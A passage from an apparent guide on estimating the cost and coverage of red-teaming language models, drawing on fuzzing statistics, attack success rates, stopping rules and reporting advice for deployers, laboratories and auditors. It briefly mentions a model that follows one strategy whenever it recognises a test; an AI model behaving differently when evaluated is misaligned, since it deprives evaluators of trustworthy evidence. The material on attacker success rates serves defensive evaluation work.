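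A red team could sort answers into kinds in the same way. Suppose 2,000 independent attempts produce no harmful answer, but 12 kinds of harmless answer appear exactly once. The chance of a new kind on the next attempt is about 0.6%, which is also a rough upper limit on the chance of a harmful one. The rule of three gives a tighter upper limit of 0.15% from the same test, so Good-Turing adds little when there have been no failures. It is more useful once a red team has found some failures and wants to estimate how soon it will find a new one.

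The pilot broke 14 requests exactly once in 50 rounds, so the estimated number of newly broken requests in the next round is 14/50, or 0.28. At $10 a round, the next new success should cost about $36.

The estimate covers only what this procedure could find. *STADS* limits its claim to errors within the fuzzer's search space, and a red team's estimate has the same limit. If every prompt is in English, the number of rare results can't be used to estimate failures in other languages.

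### When discoveries come together, or the search learns

Good-Turing can greatly overestimate the chance of a discovery if many discoveries arrive at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program with a rarely visited branch. When the 100th input enters the branch, the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21. That estimate is useless as a limit on a probability, which can't exceed 1.

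Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such element. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, the typical error of their estimate was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped when the Good-Turing estimate fell below a set limit would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who applied the same limit to Lee and Böhme's estimate.

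In red-teaming, one new version of a prompt can break many requests at once. If all 14 of the pilot's single successes had come in the same round, Lee and Böhme's count would be one round in 50, or 0.02, instead of 0.28. This is another reason to record which version of a prompt produced each success.

A search that learns from its earlier results causes a more dangerous error. Greybox fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias and reports that the usual estimators substantially understated the true risk. An engineer who trusted them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the level she thought she had reached. The paper proposes new estimators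 that account for the bias.

Red teamers who adapt create the same problem, and there is no evidence yet that the fuzzing corrections work for them. A simpler remedy is to count whole campaigns, as Kaur does for tests without failures. Suppose the company's ten expert campaigns find eight weaknesses, five of which each turn up in only one campaign. An eleventh campaign would then be expected to find 5/10, or half, of a new weakness, at a cost of $1,600 per new weakness. This method works only if the experts don't share what they learn and the campaigns are about equally long. With only ten campaigns, the estimate is also very rough.

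### The rising price of discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries grow with effort, using more than four years of computer time on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the known bugs. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up the records of real campaigns. They left out the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the computing power needed in practice would be higher.

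The forecast from the pilot has much the same shape:

| Attempts per request | Requests broken, of 200 | Assumed cost of the extra attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | |
| 100 | 54 | $500 |
| 200 | 63 | $1,000 |
| 400 | 72 | $2,000 |
| 800 | 81 | $4,000 |

Each doubling of the budget breaks about nine or ten more requests, so the price of a new one rises from about $50 to more than $400. If the purpose is to find and fix faults, the company can stop when the next fault costs more to find than fixing it would save. For software, Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of running the fuzzer and handling the bugs with the cost of patching vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have prevented. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the simpler example of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

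An attacker who uses the same method also needs increasing effort to find each new success. Repeating a known success takes much less effort, so the company gains more from fixing what it has already found than from finding a few more.

A rule based on the cost of finding faults is no use for certifying a model, though, because a fault that is expensive to find can still do unacceptable harm. The evaluator then has to base the budget on the tolerated rate.

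### When to stop buying attempts

For a harm with a tolerated rate of 1 in 5 million, the company would need about 15 million independent prompts without a failure. At $0.05 each, they would cost $750,000. A frontier laboratory could afford that, but it would struggle to write 15 million independent prompts or find a judge reliable enough to score them, so it should spend the money on something else.

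One option is to use better attackers, since one campaign that separates unsafe models from safe ones can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. For Kaur, the most important open question here is whether adaptive attackers can find rare failures in far fewer attempts than random testing needs. If they can, evaluators could test for some failure rates that are now too low to test.

Another option is to make failures less likely. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters for the user's input, the model's reasoning and its output, so that one can catch what another misses. Each filter is easier to test than the whole system because it fails more often, but the filters may not fail independently.

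Monitoring reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets. If the company closed accounts after 50 attempts instead of 1,000, the scripted attacker's expected success rate would fall from 42% to 22%, provided new accounts were hard to get. Closing accounts earlier may cost less than measuring the 42% more precisely.

For the most severe harms, the company also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model's answers, such as an examination of its internal activity. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, more tests of its behaviour provide less information than one would expect from their number.

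### What to report

A reader needs to be able to tell how hard the evaluator looked and what the result would be for a more persistent attacker. A short report should contain:

- the decision, the attackers considered, and the tolerated rate with the assumptions behind it
- the number of requests, attempts per request and prompt families
- the number of expert campaigns, with the hours, skill and access involved
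- success rates at attempt counts fixed in advance, with intervals, and forecasts clearly separated from measurements
- the judge's errors, as found by human readers
- the stopping rule and any departure from it
- the total cost, including staff

### Advice for different evaluators

*A small deployer* can't change the underlying model and shouldn't try to repeat its developer's weapons tests. It should choose a model with published red-teaming results at several attempt counts, then test its own product, including any tools and private data that the developer never saw. About 300 varied requests without a failure would bound the failure rate at 1%. The calls would cost $15 at the assumed price. After that, limiting repeated attempts and reviewing the logs regularly are probably better uses of money than a larger test.

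A deployer can also use the logs to make a forecast, even though users make different numbers of attempts at each request. Feng and colleagues simulated logs like this, with an average of 50 attempts per request, and their forecasts of ASR@200 for GPT-4.1-mini were off by 0.3 to 5.8 points. Real users change their approach after a refusal, so a deployer should expect larger errors.

*A frontier laboratory* can usually afford all the model calls it needs, so it should spend most of its budget on skilled attackers, varied requests and reliable judges, which are scarcer. It can use cheap random search to find the weaker areas and send its experts there first, while keeping some campaigns for areas that look strong. It should test every attack on a positive control and use the same attempt counts for every model. For dangerous capabilities, it also has to raise token budgets until scores stop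 rising, or report that they were still rising at the end of the test.

An outside auditor usually has less time and access than the developer, so repeating the whole evaluation on a smaller scale is a poor use of the budget. Kaur argues that independent evaluators are especially useful for judging whether a test was large and varied enough to support the claim based on it. An auditor can start by recalculating the intervals from the developer's raw counts and rereading a random sample of the answers.

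The auditor should spend the rest of its budget on things the developer couldn't prepare for, such as requests it has never seen and a few campaigns by people who didn't work on the original test. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep collections of such requests under controlled access so developers can't train on them. Before starting, the auditor should agree on access, working time and the right to publish. It should report any refusal of access alongside the results.
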